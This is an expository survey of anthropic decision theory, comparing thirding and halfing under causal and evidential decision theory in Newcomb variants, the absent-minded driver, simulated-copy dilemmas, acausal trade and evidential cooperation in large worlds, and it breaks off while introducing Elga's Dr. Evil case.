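The general rule, generalised thirding, sets an agent's credence that it is in a given position to the expected number of agents in that position divided by the expected number in all positions. Philosophers also call this rule the Self-Indication Assumption. *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022) defends it against its main rival, the Self-Sampling Assumption, which is one way of generalising halfing. The best-known objection to thirding is the "Presumptuous Philosopher", who is nearly certain of whichever cosmological theory predicts the most observers before anyone has made astronomical observations. Carlsmith thinks that believers in the rule should consider accepting this consequence.

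### Five thresholds

If the predictor may put $1,000,000 in the opaque box, an agent takes one box under either rule. To find where the rules disagree, let M be that sum. Before the coin toss, a policy of one-boxing is worth 0.75M and a policy of two-boxing is worth 0.25M + $1,000, so one-boxing is the better policy if M is above $2,000.

A CDT agent facing the boxes counts M only in the case where she is the simulation, because her choice causes the predictor to fill the box only in that case. She counts the loss of $1,000 only in the cases where she is real. An EDT agent counts M whenever the coin landed tails, whether she is real or simulated, because her choice then matches the one that causes the predictor to fill the box. She also counts the loss of $1,000 in every case, since the real agent chooses as she does.

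| Rule | Credence used | Gain from taking one box instead of both | Takes one box if M exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan before the toss | Tails: 1/2 | M/2 − $1,000 | $2,000 |
| CDT with thirding | Simulation: 1/3 | M/3 − 2/3 × $1,000 | $2,000 |
| CDT with halfing | Simulation: 1/4 | M/4 − 3/4 × $1,000 | $3,000 |
| EDT with halfing | Tails: 1/2 | M/2 − $1,000 | $2,000 |
| EDT with thirding | Tails: 2/3 | 2M/3 − $1,000 | $1,500 |

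CDT with thirding matches the best plan because two of its features offset each other. Thirding gives the tails world extra weight because it holds two agents, but CDT splits the policy's consequences between them, crediting the simulation's choice with gaining M and the real agent's with losing $1,000. Summing over all the agents who might be choosing therefore counts each consequence once. (An average of 1.5 agents face the boxes per toss, and multiplying the CDT thirder's gain by 1.5 gives exactly M/2 − $1,000.) EDT with thirding credits both agents with the whole outcome, so it counts everything that happens after tails twice. CDT with halfing splits the consequences without giving the tails world extra weight, so it undercounts what happens after tails.

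The mistakes cost money when M lies between the thresholds. If M is $2,500, a CDT halfer takes both boxes and averages $1,625, when taking one would have averaged $1,875. If M is $1,800, an EDT thirder takes one box and averages $1,350, when taking both would have averaged $1,450.

*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) studies how far arguments can go in showing that a CDT agent should be a thirder and an EDT agent a halfer (beliefs *de se* are beliefs about oneself). In one version of Sleeping Beauty from the paper, playing Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and playing Right pays 2 at each of the two wakings if it landed tails. Before the toss, always playing Left has an expected value of 2.5 and always playing Right has an expected value of 2. An EDT thirder counts the payoffs from both tails wakings, compares 1/3 × 5 with 2/3 × 4, and plays Right. A CDT thirder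 counts only the 2 from the present waking, compares 5/3 with 4/3, and plays Left.

EDT with halfing also chooses badly in some games. In another of the paper's games, the coin can land heads, tails or on its edge. Always playing Left is worth 2 and always playing Right is worth 4/3, yet an EDT halfer plays Right. A game with those values might work as follows. Beauty wakes in a red room after heads, in a blue room after tails, and once in each room after an edge. Left pays 3 after heads or tails, and Right pays 2 per waking after an edge. In the red room, she rules out tails and gives heads and edge a credence of one half each, so Left looks worth 1.5. If she takes her choice as evidence that she would choose the same in the blue room, Right looks worth half of 4, which is 2. She reasons the same way in the blue room. An edge had only a one in three chance, but she can't rule it out in either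 room, so she gives it a credence of one half wherever she wakes.

So how well a decision theory fits with a rule for self-locating belief depends on the class of games. The 2017 paper shows that thirding does well with causal reasoning when payoffs add up across wakings, but it leaves open whether another natural class of games favours halfing. Neither result will persuade someone who thinks that credences should depend only on evidence.

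### The absent-minded driver

The number of copies depends only on the coin in the case of the coin-tossing predictor, but in an older problem it also depends on the agent's policy. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes an absent-minded man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

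If he can't randomise, the best plan is to drive straight on and accept the motel. But when he reaches an exit, he knows his plan was to drive on, so he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Turning off then seems to be worth half of 4, or 2, which is more than the 1 he gets at the motel. He now wants to change the plan, even though he always knew he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed since he was in the bar. If he expects to turn off, however, he can infer that he is at the first exit, where he should drive on.

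The driver can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. His policy also determines how many exits he reaches, which is 1 + p on average. At p = 2/3, he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so by generalised thirding his credence in being at the first exit is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Piccione and Rubinstein call such beliefs "consistent" and justify them by the long-run share of visits that a driver with this policy would make to each exit.

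A CDT driver with these beliefs holds his behaviour at the other exit fixed. Turning off now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 8/5. If he is at the first exit and continues, his expected payoff is 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he is at the second and continues, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 8/5. Since he is indifferent, he has no reason to depart from the plan.

Oddly, he now expects 8/5 from a plan that was worth 4/3 in the bar. Grove and Halpern pointed out in a response to the original paper that he would have sold his place in the game for 4/3 before setting out but would refuse the same offer at an exit, though he was certain to reach one. The discrepancy arises because thirding counts a drive's payoff once for each exit the drive reaches. A drive that ends at the first exit has a payoff of zero, and every drive with a nonzero payoff reaches both exits. Thirding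 therefore counts every nonzero payoff twice, then divides by the average number of exits reached, 1 + p. If V is the policy's value in the bar, its value at an exit is 2V/(1 + p).

An EDT driver with thirding would maximise this second quantity by choosing a p of about 0.53, because turning off more often divides the same payoffs among fewer exits. The table applies all four pairings.

| Rule | Probability of continuing | Value in the bar |
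|---|---|---|
| Best plan; CDT with thirding; EDT with halfing | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| CDT with halfing | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT with thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |

As with the boxes, two pairings reach the best plan, and the other two miss it in opposite directions. The two successful pairings are not equivalent. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that CDT with generalised thirding and EDT with a generalised form of halfing accept exactly the same policies in games where the agent never faces the same situation twice in one play. That result does not cover the driver or the agent whom the predictor simulates after tails, because both may face the same situation twice.

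Economists have disagreed over whether the driver should hold his choice at the other exit fixed. The case for doing so is that he isn't there, and, as *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) puts the causal idea, his choice at this exit doesn't cause any change in what he does at the other. Aumann, Hart and Perry thought that only wizardry would let him control it. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, answer that it would be just as strange for him to treat a change of mind now as a one-off, when he will face identical circumstances later. They report that if he assumes that whatever policy he picks will also apply at any later exit, the only one he can stick to is to turn off with probability 5/9. Judged from the bar, that policy has an expected payoff of about 1.19. It differs from the EDT thirder's policy because the driver treats his credence of being at the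 first exit as given while he chooses.

### Policies that justify themselves

The CDT driver assumes that he follows a certain policy and then asks whether he has a reason to depart from it. A policy that passes this test is "ratifiable". Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, when all the copies run the same procedure and want the same outcome, the best policy ex ante is always ratifiable for a CDT agent with thirding. But a ratifiable policy may not be the best ex ante, because the test only detects gains from changing one choice while the rest stay the same.

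Counting simulated copies can matter a lot in MacAskill's Bomb. Suppose the predictor simulated the agent seeing a bomb in the left box, and the simulation cares about the real person's life and money. If the agent expects to take Left, the simulation always sees a bomb, but the real person sees one only once in 10^24 cases. When she sees a bomb, she should therefore be almost certain that she is the simulation, so Left is the right choice because it saves the real person $100. If she expects to take Right, both the simulation and the real person see a bomb, and she thinks she is equally likely to be either. Right is then the right choice, because taking Left would mean a 50% chance of death to save $100. Both policies are therefore ratifiable. The proof guarantees that the best policy ex ante is ratifiable, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to pick that policy over the other.

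The transparent boxes don't have this problem. If the simulation sees a full second box, a CDT agent who expects to take both boxes has a strong reason to leave the $1,000 instead. Leaving it costs her $1,000 if she is the real agent, but gains the real agent about $1 million if she is the simulation. She therefore leaves it whichever policy she started from.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives another sign that the CDT and EDT tests may be too permissive. A better memory shouldn't hurt a player with no opponents, since he can ignore what he remembers, and it never makes his best policy worse. But the worst policy that passes either test can become worse by an arbitrarily large factor when he gains perfect recall. The paper's stricter versions of the tests remove this problem for a single player with perfect recall, because only the best policy passes them. That guarantee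 doesn't cover an agent who shares her choices with simulations, because she doesn't have perfect recall.

### When simulations can represent a dependence

In the cases so far, the predictor has either run a copy of the agent or ignored her. In real cases, one party's behaviour may depend on another's in more complicated ways, as when two siblings reason alike but not identically. Cooper and colleagues mainly ask whether a CDT agent can treat any such dependence as if it came from simulations, form beliefs about which simulation she might be, and so arrive at the best policy ex ante.

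The example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

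Dorothea can get this curve by imagining that on each occasion Theodora runs three simulations of her, then with probability 5/6 does what most of them do, and otherwise does the opposite. Six simulated Dorotheas then exist for each real one, so by thirding she is 6/7 confident that she is a simulation. If she is, cooperating may lead Theodora to cooperate. If she is real, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. The best policy ex ante is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is worth about 2.19, and CDT with thirding permits it. It also permits defecting for certain, which is worth 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36, which is worth 1.68 and is her worst policy.

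The method works exactly when one can write the other party's response as a polynomial in the agent's probabilities with no negative coefficients. One response that fails this test is to cooperate for certain when the agent tosses a fair coin and defect for certain when the agent is certain to choose one option, whichever option it is. Nobody could produce this response by running simulations and watching what they do, because a hundred simulated coin-tossers will occasionally all make the same choice and be mistaken for agents whose choice is certain.

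If the response is merely continuous, meaning that small changes in the agent's policy never make it jump, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes, and the best policies in the approximate problems approach the best policy in the true one. But Cooper and colleagues warn that this result is weaker than it sounds, because an approximation with enough small wiggles can make almost any policy pass the CDT test in the approximate problem.

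### Generalised generalised thirding

The paper's last method drops the simulations. It relies on the fact that CDT needs to know only what would follow from a small change in the agent's policy. Suppose Dorothea shifts her policy by a small step ε towards some action a. If Theodora's response F is smooth, it shifts as well, by approximately

ε × ρ × [τ(a) − F]

where τ(a) is the policy towards which she moves and ρ is how fast she moves there relative to Dorothea. "Generalised generalised thirding" uses ρ as a weight. Dorothea's credence that she is really in Theodora's position is proportional to ρ times the expected number of times that Theodora acts, and she believes that choosing a in that position would result in τ(a). If Theodora is an exact copy, one can set ρ to 1 and τ(a) to a, which gives ordinary generalised thirding.

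In a second version of the twins' problem, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random a fifth of the time, and Theodora's probability of cooperating involves a square root, which no finite number of simulations can reproduce. The method still works if, for example, Dorothea has a weight of 0.8 and Theodora, who acts twice, has a weight of 2. Dorothea's credence in being herself is then 0.8/(0.8 + 4) = 1/6. Cooperating lowers her payoff by 2 if she is Dorothea and raises it by an average of 0.6 if she is Theodora, so her expected gain is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6. She therefore cooperates with certainty, which is also the best policy ex ante.

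The main theorem covers any problem in which the responses are smooth in this sense. A policy is ratifiable under the new rule if and only if no small change to it would raise its ex ante value to first order. The best policy always meets this condition, but other policies may too.

The drawback is that the credences no longer look like beliefs about where one is. A problem allows infinitely many sets of weights, because one can double ρ and halve the distance to τ(a) without changing their product. In the twins' problem, another of the paper's methods gives Dorothea a credence of 1/3 in being herself, twice what this method gives, and recommends the same act. No evidence could show which figure is correct. In this method's defence, the weights depend only on how the other parties respond. Cooper and colleagues don't allow a theory of self-locating belief to depend on the payoffs, so nobody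 can adjust the credences to favour the act they want.

### Where the approach fails

Cooper and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can handle every discontinuous response by the predictor. For example, a demon offers an agent a bottle of wine, which he has poisoned if and only if he predicted that she would drink with probability above zero. Good wine is worth 1 to her, no wine 0, and poisoned wine −100. Her best policy ex ante is never to drink.

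A CDT agent can't settle on never drinking. If she expects never to drink, she expects the wine to be good, so if she is the real agent, she would gain 1 by drinking it. She may instead be a simulation in the demon's mind, in which case deciding to drink would make him poison the bottle. But she expects the real agent not to drink, so the poison would hurt nobody. She therefore prefers to drink if she thinks there is any chance she is real.

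The proof needs only two conditions on the agent's beliefs, and either would be hard to give up. First, she gives some credence to being an exact copy of herself that really exists, and she thinks her choice makes a difference in that copy's situation. Second, she gives no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

The trouble comes from the jump. Suppose the demon instead ran N simulations and poisoned the wine if any of them drank. The best policy would then be to drink with a probability of about 1/(202N), which for a hundred simulations is one chance in 20,200. This probability shrinks towards zero as N grows but never reaches it, and an agent using CDT with thirding can accept the policy for every N. The case would be different if the demon could read the agent's source code and check whether it ever outputs "drink", because he could then learn more than any number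 of simulations would show him.

The approach also assumes that copies randomise independently. Suppose a predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in whichever of two boxes the simulation doesn't take, and the agent may pay $1 to take a box. If she and the simulation toss separate coins, choosing a box at random earns her 50 cents on average. If they share the same random numbers, she always picks the same box as the simulation, which is empty, so she should take neither. A CDT agent still wants to take the box she thinks the simulation is less likely to have taken, no matter which of the rules for self-locating belief she follows.

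### The "sim" button

All these results depend on the copies wanting the same thing. *Simulation argument meets decision theory* drops that assumption and lets the agent's action create the copies. A woman, X, faces a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", she gets 1 and the computer runs a thousand copies of her, each facing what looks like the same choice. If she presses "not sim", she gets 0.9 and the computer runs no copies. A copy gets 0.2 for pressing "sim" and 0.1 for pressing "not sim", and neither button creates further copies. X and the copies reason identically, and each cares only about what she receives.

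Suppose an EDT agent doesn't know whether she is X. If she presses "sim", then so did X, so there are 1,001 people in her position and she is X with probability 1/1001. Her expected payoff is (1 + 1,000 × 0.2)/1,001, or about 0.201. If she presses "not sim", the copies don't exist, so she must be X and gets 0.9. She therefore presses "not sim" because its expected payoff is higher.

Yet pressing "sim" gives her 0.1 more whether she is X or a copy, so a CDT agent would press it whatever her credence in being X. Several commenters thought that this settled the matter, but another pointed out that the same reasoning supports two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

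The comparison with Newcomb's problem doesn't justify the EDT agent's choice. People who take one box end up richer than people who take both, but nobody ends up better off because X is disposed to press "not sim". X herself gets 0.9 instead of 1, and the copies, who would have had 0.2 each, never run. The 0.201 and the 0.9 are averages over different groups of people, and pressing "sim" lowers the average by adding a thousand people with small payoffs. It lowers what X expects to get without lowering what she actually gets. A commenter compared this to erasing the evidence of global warming from everyone's mind, which would make people expect a catastrophe less without making one less likely.

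The refusal doesn't depend on thirding either. The case has no coin, and halfers and thirders both divide credence evenly among the people in a single world, so both arrive at 1/1001. The refusal comes from combining selfish payoffs with a credence that depends on the act. If all 1,001 people wanted X to do well, an EDT agent would compare 1 with 0.9 and press "sim". If they all wanted the total to be high, she would compare 201 with 0.9 and also press it.

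Some commenters therefore concluded that the selfish payoffs make no sense. They held that a utility function assigns numbers to whole histories of the world, and that two physically identical agents must have the same utility function. Others replied that a utility function can also depend on which person in the history the agent is, and that an agent can average over the people she might be. One commenter granted that an agent can calculate this average but doubted that the result means anything.

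The answer may depend on what X thinks would happen to *her*. One commenter argued that if sharing her psychology is enough for a copy to continue X, then by pressing "sim" she mostly turns into people who get 0.2, and she should refuse even if everyone will know afterwards who is who. If only the original body continues her, pressing "sim" makes her less sure of her position without making it worse. Another puzzle in the post arises if the computer waits a year before running the copies, because an EDT agent who presses "not sim" would then seem to be choosing what year it is.

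With the post's payoffs, a CDT agent can ignore the question of whether she is X or a copy. Another commenter suggested reversing the payoffs for the copies, so that a copy gets 0.2 for "not sim" and 0.1 for "sim". (Anyone able to run copies could use such payoffs as an offer or a threat.) X then gains 0.1 from "sim" and a copy loses 0.1, so a CDT agent is indifferent only if she gives the two roles equal credence. If her policy is to press "sim" with probability s, there are on average 1,000 × s copies for every X. A thirder is indifferent when s is one in a thousand. A halfer's credence that she is a copy is (1,000/1,001) × s, so she is indifferent when s is just over a half. Asking what X would have wanted beforehand doesn't decide between the two views, because X, knowing that she is the original and caring only about herself, would have wanted to press "sim" every time.

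## Probability of existing as a weight in acausal trade

In acausal trade, two agents reach a deal although they can't interact causally (Armstrong 2019, *"Fully" acausal trade*). According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Acausal trade*, the agents need not be similar or know whether the other exists. Each may therefore have to estimate the probability that a suitable partner exists, which affects how much it is worth giving.

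### Giving to an agent that may not exist

Armstrong set out a simple model in 2017, in a series of LessWrong posts also called *Acausal trade*. There are several rooms, and in each room an agent exists with some probability. An agent can act only in its own room, where it can give up some of its utility to raise another agent's. The agents never meet or exchange messages, and nobody enforces a trade. A CDT agent gives nothing, because its gift doesn't cause anyone else to give. An FDT agent may give if its reasoning is linked to the others' closely enough that each would give only if the others would.

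If two agents are certain to exist, each can give up some of its own utility to raise the other's. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by x, it loses x of its own for each further unit, so raising the other's utility by g in total takes g²/2. If each agent expects the other to give the same amount, its net gain is g − g²/2, which is highest at g = 1. Each then gives up 1/2 and receives 1, a net gain of 1/2.

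If each agent exists with probability p, independently of the other, an agent that exists receives g only if the other does too, so its expected gain is pg − g²/2. This is highest at g = p, where it equals p²/2. When p is one half, the gain is 1/8, a quarter of what it is when both agents are certain to exist. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease", because the partner is less likely to exist and also gives less if it does. If the agents still gave a full unit, each would lose 1/2 by giving and expect to receive 1/2, for no net gain.

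Anything else that makes a gift less likely to be returned has the same effect, such as uncertainty about what the other agent wants or a risk that the two have incompatible ideas of a fair deal. Having fewer partners doesn't by itself cause a double decrease. If n + 1 agents all certainly exist, and each can help every other on the terms above, each gains n/2, so the gain falls only in proportion to the number of partners lost. The loss is more than proportional if an agent gives up less by helping several others together than by helping them one at a time.

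### Three rules for unequal probabilities

When one agent is more likely to exist than the other, they need a rule for weighing their utilities, u1 and u2. They could maximise u1 + u2, but Armstrong points out that this creates a discontinuity. An agent would do as much for a partner with a one in a billion chance of existing as for one that certainly exists, and would then do nothing once the chance fell to zero. He considers three other rules. Let p1 and p2 be the agents' probabilities of existing and p12 the probability that both exist. Under each rule, agent 1 keeps raising u2 until the loss in u1 from one more unit of u2 reaches some limit.

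Armstrong imagines a disembodied representative of each utility function negotiating before the universe begins, behind a veil of ignorance like Rawls's. The veil rule is to maximise p1u1 + p2u2, whoever turns out to exist, where p1 and p2 are the agents' probabilities of existing and u1 and u2 are their utilities. If agent 1 gives up c units of u1 to raise u2 by one unit, the weighted sum changes by p2 − p1c, so agent 1 should stop when c reaches p2/p1.

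Under the owner rule, a utility counts only if the agent that has it exists. If agent 1 exists, u1 counts for certain, and u2 counts with probability p12/p1, the chance that agent 2 exists given that agent 1 does. Agent 1's limit is therefore p12/p1. If the two agents can never both exist, the limit is zero and agent 1 gives nothing.

The combined rule counts a utility only if its owner exists and also weights it by the owner's probability of existing. A unit of u2 then adds p2 × p12/p1 to the sum and a unit of u1 adds p1, so agent 1's limit is p2p12/p1². Swapping the subscripts gives agent 2's limits.

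Suppose p1 is 0.9, p2 is 0.3, and whether one agent exists is independent of whether the other does, so p12 is 0.27. The last two columns of the table give each agent's expected gain once it exists, if both follow the rule and the costs rise as before.

| Rule | Most agent 1 pays per unit | Most agent 2 pays per unit | Agent 1's gain | Agent 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veil | 0.33 | 3 | 0.844 | −4.200 |
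| Owner | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.225 | −0.135 |
| Combined | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.805 | −3.555 |

Under all three rules, agent 2 does worse than it would without trade. Under the owner rule, for example, it gives up 0.9²/2 = 0.405 to raise u1 by 0.9, and in return has a 90% chance of receiving 0.3, an expected gain of 0.27. Agent 2 has to give more than agent 1 under this rule because it can be fairly sure that its partner exists. When raising the other agent's utility by x means giving up x²/2, the less likely agent gains from the owner rule only if its probability of existing is more than half the other's.

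Before the universe began, agent 2's representative would also have expected to lose from the veil rule. Averaged over who exists, the rule raises u1 by 0.85 and lowers u2 by 1.05. The weighted sum still rises by 0.45 because u1 has three times the weight of u2.

Armstrong therefore considers agents that join a trade only if they gain by it, with no trade as their fallback. Agent 2 would then reject all three rules, and Armstrong notes that such refusals make any double decrease worse. Both agents could still gain from a smaller deal. If each agreed to raise the other's utility by 0.3, agent 1 would gain 0.045 and agent 2 would gain 0.225.

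The veil rule has no double decrease. When two agents are equally likely to exist, its limit is 1 however small that probability is, so each gives a full unit. The veil and owner rules differ over whether an agent's utility matters in worlds where the agent is absent, the same question that separated the two versions of Sleeping Beauty who would pay different prices for the same coupon. The usual explanation, that an agent following the owner rule updates on its own existence, doesn't account for the difference, because the owner rule gives the same limit without any updating. Before anyone exists, a planned gift from agent 1 has probability p1 of reducing agent 1's utility and probability p12 of helping agent 2, so the ratio is again p12/p1.

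### Better terms without a reward

An agent's probability of existing affects how much others will give it. If agent 2's probability, p2, rose from 0.3 to 0.6, agent 1 would give up to 0.6 per unit under the owner rule instead of up to 0.3. But agent 2 can't raise p2 by being generous, because it exists with probability 0.3 whether it would give nothing, 0.9 or 3.

The chance of selection is then the same for every policy, so the selection term p′(x)(u − u0) in the formula for a policy's value is zero. If an agent's partner reasons the same way, the agent's policy can still affect how much the partner gives. An agent that gives does so to get the return gift, not to make its own existence more likely.

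Suppose instead that a creator decides whether to build agent 2, and that agent 2's probability of existing is 0.3 plus a tenth of the amount it would give. Agent 2 values existing at 50 and not existing at 0. If it already plans to give 0.9, planning to give slightly more raises its expected utility by about 5 per extra unit through selection, while the gift itself lowers it by only about 0.35 per unit. Agent 2 should therefore plan to give much more than any of the three rules requires, even if agent 1 gives nothing back. In Armstrong's rooms, by contrast, an agent's generosity doesn't affect its chance of existing.

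### Why unusual agents gain little

In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong stresses that a distant agent knows nothing about you in particular. It may have general statistics on how often life evolves and what living things tend to want, and it may have run some simulations. If you are a very unusual agent, it will consider your existence unlikely and give you little, and because the two of you can't interact, you can't tell it that you exist.

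You can use your own existence as evidence of how common your type of agent is, but trading partners of other types can't. Suppose informed outsiders think there is a 1% chance that agents like you occupy one room in ten, and a 99% chance that they occupy one room in a million. These outsiders will put the probability of finding your type in any given room at about 0.001. You have already found one such agent, yourself, so you should be 99.9% confident that your type is common and put the probability at about 0.1. Only others of your type can make this update, and you will mostly trade with them. If they want the same things as you, there is nothing to trade.

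Unusual agents also have less reason to take part. Armstrong imagines a large human population that all want the same thing and appoint one person to decide what everyone pursues. This "utility-dictator" happens to make decisions in a way unconnected to how other humans reason. Distant agents base their treatment of humanity on what humans usually do, so the dictator can ignore the trade without losing anything those agents would have given. The population can't exploit this by picking an unusual dictator on purpose, because distant agents could predict that choice from how the population reasons.

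Armstrong concludes that there may be no acausal trade if every agent is unusual enough and wants something different enough. But there could be so many possible agents that much trade happens anyway, even if each partner is very unlikely to exist.

### Deals made before existence

Suppose that two agents each have an independent 0.3 probability of existing, and both follow the veil rule. An agent that exists gives up half a unit to provide its partner with a full unit, and has a 30% chance of receiving a unit in return, so it loses 0.2 on average. If it doesn't exist, it gives up nothing, and there is a 30% chance that the other agent exists and works for its aims, so it gains 0.3 on average. Before anyone exists, the deal is therefore worth 0.3 × −0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.15 to each. This is similar to insurance, because each agent accepts an average loss if it exists in exchange for a gain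 if it doesn't.

Armstrong argues that insurance against never existing always comes too late. He accepts that an agent who foresees problems such as counterfactual mugging should change itself in advance into one that will pay, because the change is profitable at that point. But an agent can't change itself before it exists, and once it exists, it doesn't need the insurance.

In his illustration, Omega tells you that you had an even chance of being born with "radically different and stupid" values. Do you now have a reason to promote those values? If both possible people had been simulated beforehand, the simulations could have made a deal that benefited both. You might also have a reason to agree to the deal if you were unsure whether you were one of the simulations. But if you know that you are the person who was actually born, you lose something and gain nothing by promoting the other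 person's values.

Armstrong allows for two other cases in which agreeing may be worthwhile. In the first, a large group of existing agents enforces deals of this kind, so refusing would have ordinary bad consequences. In the second, the worlds in which you were never born are also real, and you care what happens in them. The people there would then be existing trading partners, like the agents in the other rooms.

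An updateless agent can cooperate without having made an agreement before birth. Suppose that whichever of the two people is born can set back their own values by 1 to advance the other's by 3. If both would do this, each person's values lose 1 half the time and gain 3 half the time, for an average gain of 1. An updateless agent can still calculate that average after it is born. It agrees with Armstrong that an agent in its position doesn't gain by helping, but it doesn't think this should decide whether it helps.

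Someone making this reply could add that Armstrong's test makes a lot depend on timing. You could have committed yourself to the deal if the coin that settled your values landed a minute after you came into existence, but not if it landed a minute before. Armstrong can accept this, since a homeowner can likewise buy insurance a minute before a fire but not a minute after.

But refusing to update isn't enough to justify the deal. The average gain of 1 includes a gain to your values in a world where you don't exist. The owner rule gives that gain no weight, and since the two people can't both exist, even an updateless agent whose values follow this rule would give up nothing. The deal also depends on the other person reasoning as you do, which someone with radically different and stupid values may not.

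Such deals also have no obvious stopping point. If you owe something to one person who might have existed in your place, you presumably owe something to everyone who might have, so every agent would maximise the same weighted sum of all possible utilities. The agents would need to agree on the weights without meeting and decide how much effort to spend on excluding logically impossible agents. Armstrong thinks this arrangement is possible but doubts that anyone has a reason to enter it.

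He adds that an FDT agent that refuses such deals will never gain by changing its mind, so people need not accept them or build agents that do. Refusing therefore passes the stability test that Yudkowsky and Soares use against CDT. Accepting also passes if the agent judges itself by the averages before birth.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Armstrong's model treats each agent as a single individual that may or may not exist. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) instead assumes that the universe is so large that it almost certainly contains many agents who reason much as we do, some of them with different values. We can't affect them, but if we choose to promote their values alongside our own, this is evidence that they will do the same for ours. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) argues that all participants should maximise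 the same impartially weighted sum of their utilities. This resembles Armstrong's veil rule, except that all the participants exist.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turns the idea into a formal bargaining problem. There are n players in separate universes, and each has a type, which covers its values and its circumstances. Let p(t′|t) be the probability that a player of type t gives to any other player being of type t′. If each type t′ follows a strategy that produces a utility of α(t′, t) for a player of type t, that player's expected utility is

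α(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′|t) α(t′, t)

where the sum runs over all types, including its own. The α(t, t) at the front is what the player does for itself. When n is large, the sum swamps it.

For example, suppose there are a million other players, and you expect three quarters of them to share your values and one quarter to have a particular set of other values. In a proposed compromise, every player gives up 1 unit by its own values to produce b units by the other type's. Your own sacrifice is negligible, but if you compromise, you should expect the 750,000 players like you to do the same, for a loss of 750,000 units by your values. The 250,000 players of the other type produce 250,000 × b units by your values, so the compromise is worthwhile for you if b is above 3. Losses and gains both grow in proportion to the number of players, so this threshold depends on the ratio of the two types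 and would still be 3 with a billion players.

A low weight can also have several causes. Treutlein shows that, in a large population, doubting that a type of agent reasons enough like you to cooperate has the same effect as thinking there are fewer such agents. An agent whose decisions are unrelated to yours contributes as little to the trade as one that doesn't exist.

The gains fall as the other type becomes less likely, and they fall at a rate that depends on how quickly returns diminish. The table applies Treutlein's formulas to two equally common types that each think other players are more likely to share their own values. If utility grows with the square root of the resources spent, doubling someone's utility takes four times the resources. If it grows with the logarithm, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility, so a player with a billion units can give away half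 of them and lose very little of its own utility.

| Probability that another player is of the other type | Gain from trade, square-root utility | Gain from trade, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9.4% |

In the square-root column, gains fall roughly with the square of the probability once it is small, which is Armstrong's double decrease. With logarithmic utility and ample resources, they fall roughly in proportion to the probability. An unusual agent therefore fares much better if what everyone wants has steeply diminishing returns.

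Treutlein also prevents the losses that agent 2 suffered under Armstrong's rules, by using the Nash bargaining solution as the compromise. This solution maximises the product of the types' gains over what each would get without a deal, with each gain raised to the power of that type's prior probability. More common types therefore get more weight, but no type ends up worse off than it would be without a deal. Suppose all players agree that any given player has a 75% chance of being one type and a 25% chance of being the other. With square-root utility, the common type gets 0.75 and the rare type 0.25 if everyone pursues only their own values. The bargain raises these to about 0.92 and 0.39, so the rare type gains proportionally more.

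The weights also depend less on arbitrary choices than Armstrong's do. Multiplying an agent's utility function by ten leaves its preferences unchanged, but it can change which policy maximises the sum of the agents' utilities, though not which maximises their product. Armstrong avoids this problem by taking the scale of each utility function as given.

But distant agents need not settle on this bargain. Treutlein uses dependency equilibria, which are sets of beliefs about what everyone will do such that each agent's act is best given what it indicates about the others. Any outcome that is at least as good for every type as having no deal can be a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein suggests that similar agents might converge on the Nash solution because it follows from simple principles. Some might still do better by forming a smaller group, and two types that cooperate can leave a third worse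 off than if nobody had cooperated.

As in Armstrong's rooms, cooperating doesn't make anyone more likely to exist. The model treats the probability of each type as fixed, and a decision to cooperate is evidence about what similar agents do. Treutlein sees no principled distinction between this kind of cooperation and acausal trade in general. To judge what her choice implies about a distant partner's, an agent has to work out what a similar reasoner would decide, while that reasoner is trying to work out the same thing about her. Agents in ECL rely on their similarity, but in acausal trade more broadly they could rely on simulating each other, which Treutlein thinks is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

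## Bargaining by simulating the other party

A simulator can also bargain with an agent by using her doubt about whether she is the simulation. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon and is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false messages, tells him that it has made a duplicate of him, Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the base. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading this message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well; otherwise it will torture him.

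The Force can't hurt Dr. Evil. But whoever reads the message can't tell whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup, and if he is Dup, he will suffer unless he surrenders. Elga concludes that he should surrender.

### The indifference principle

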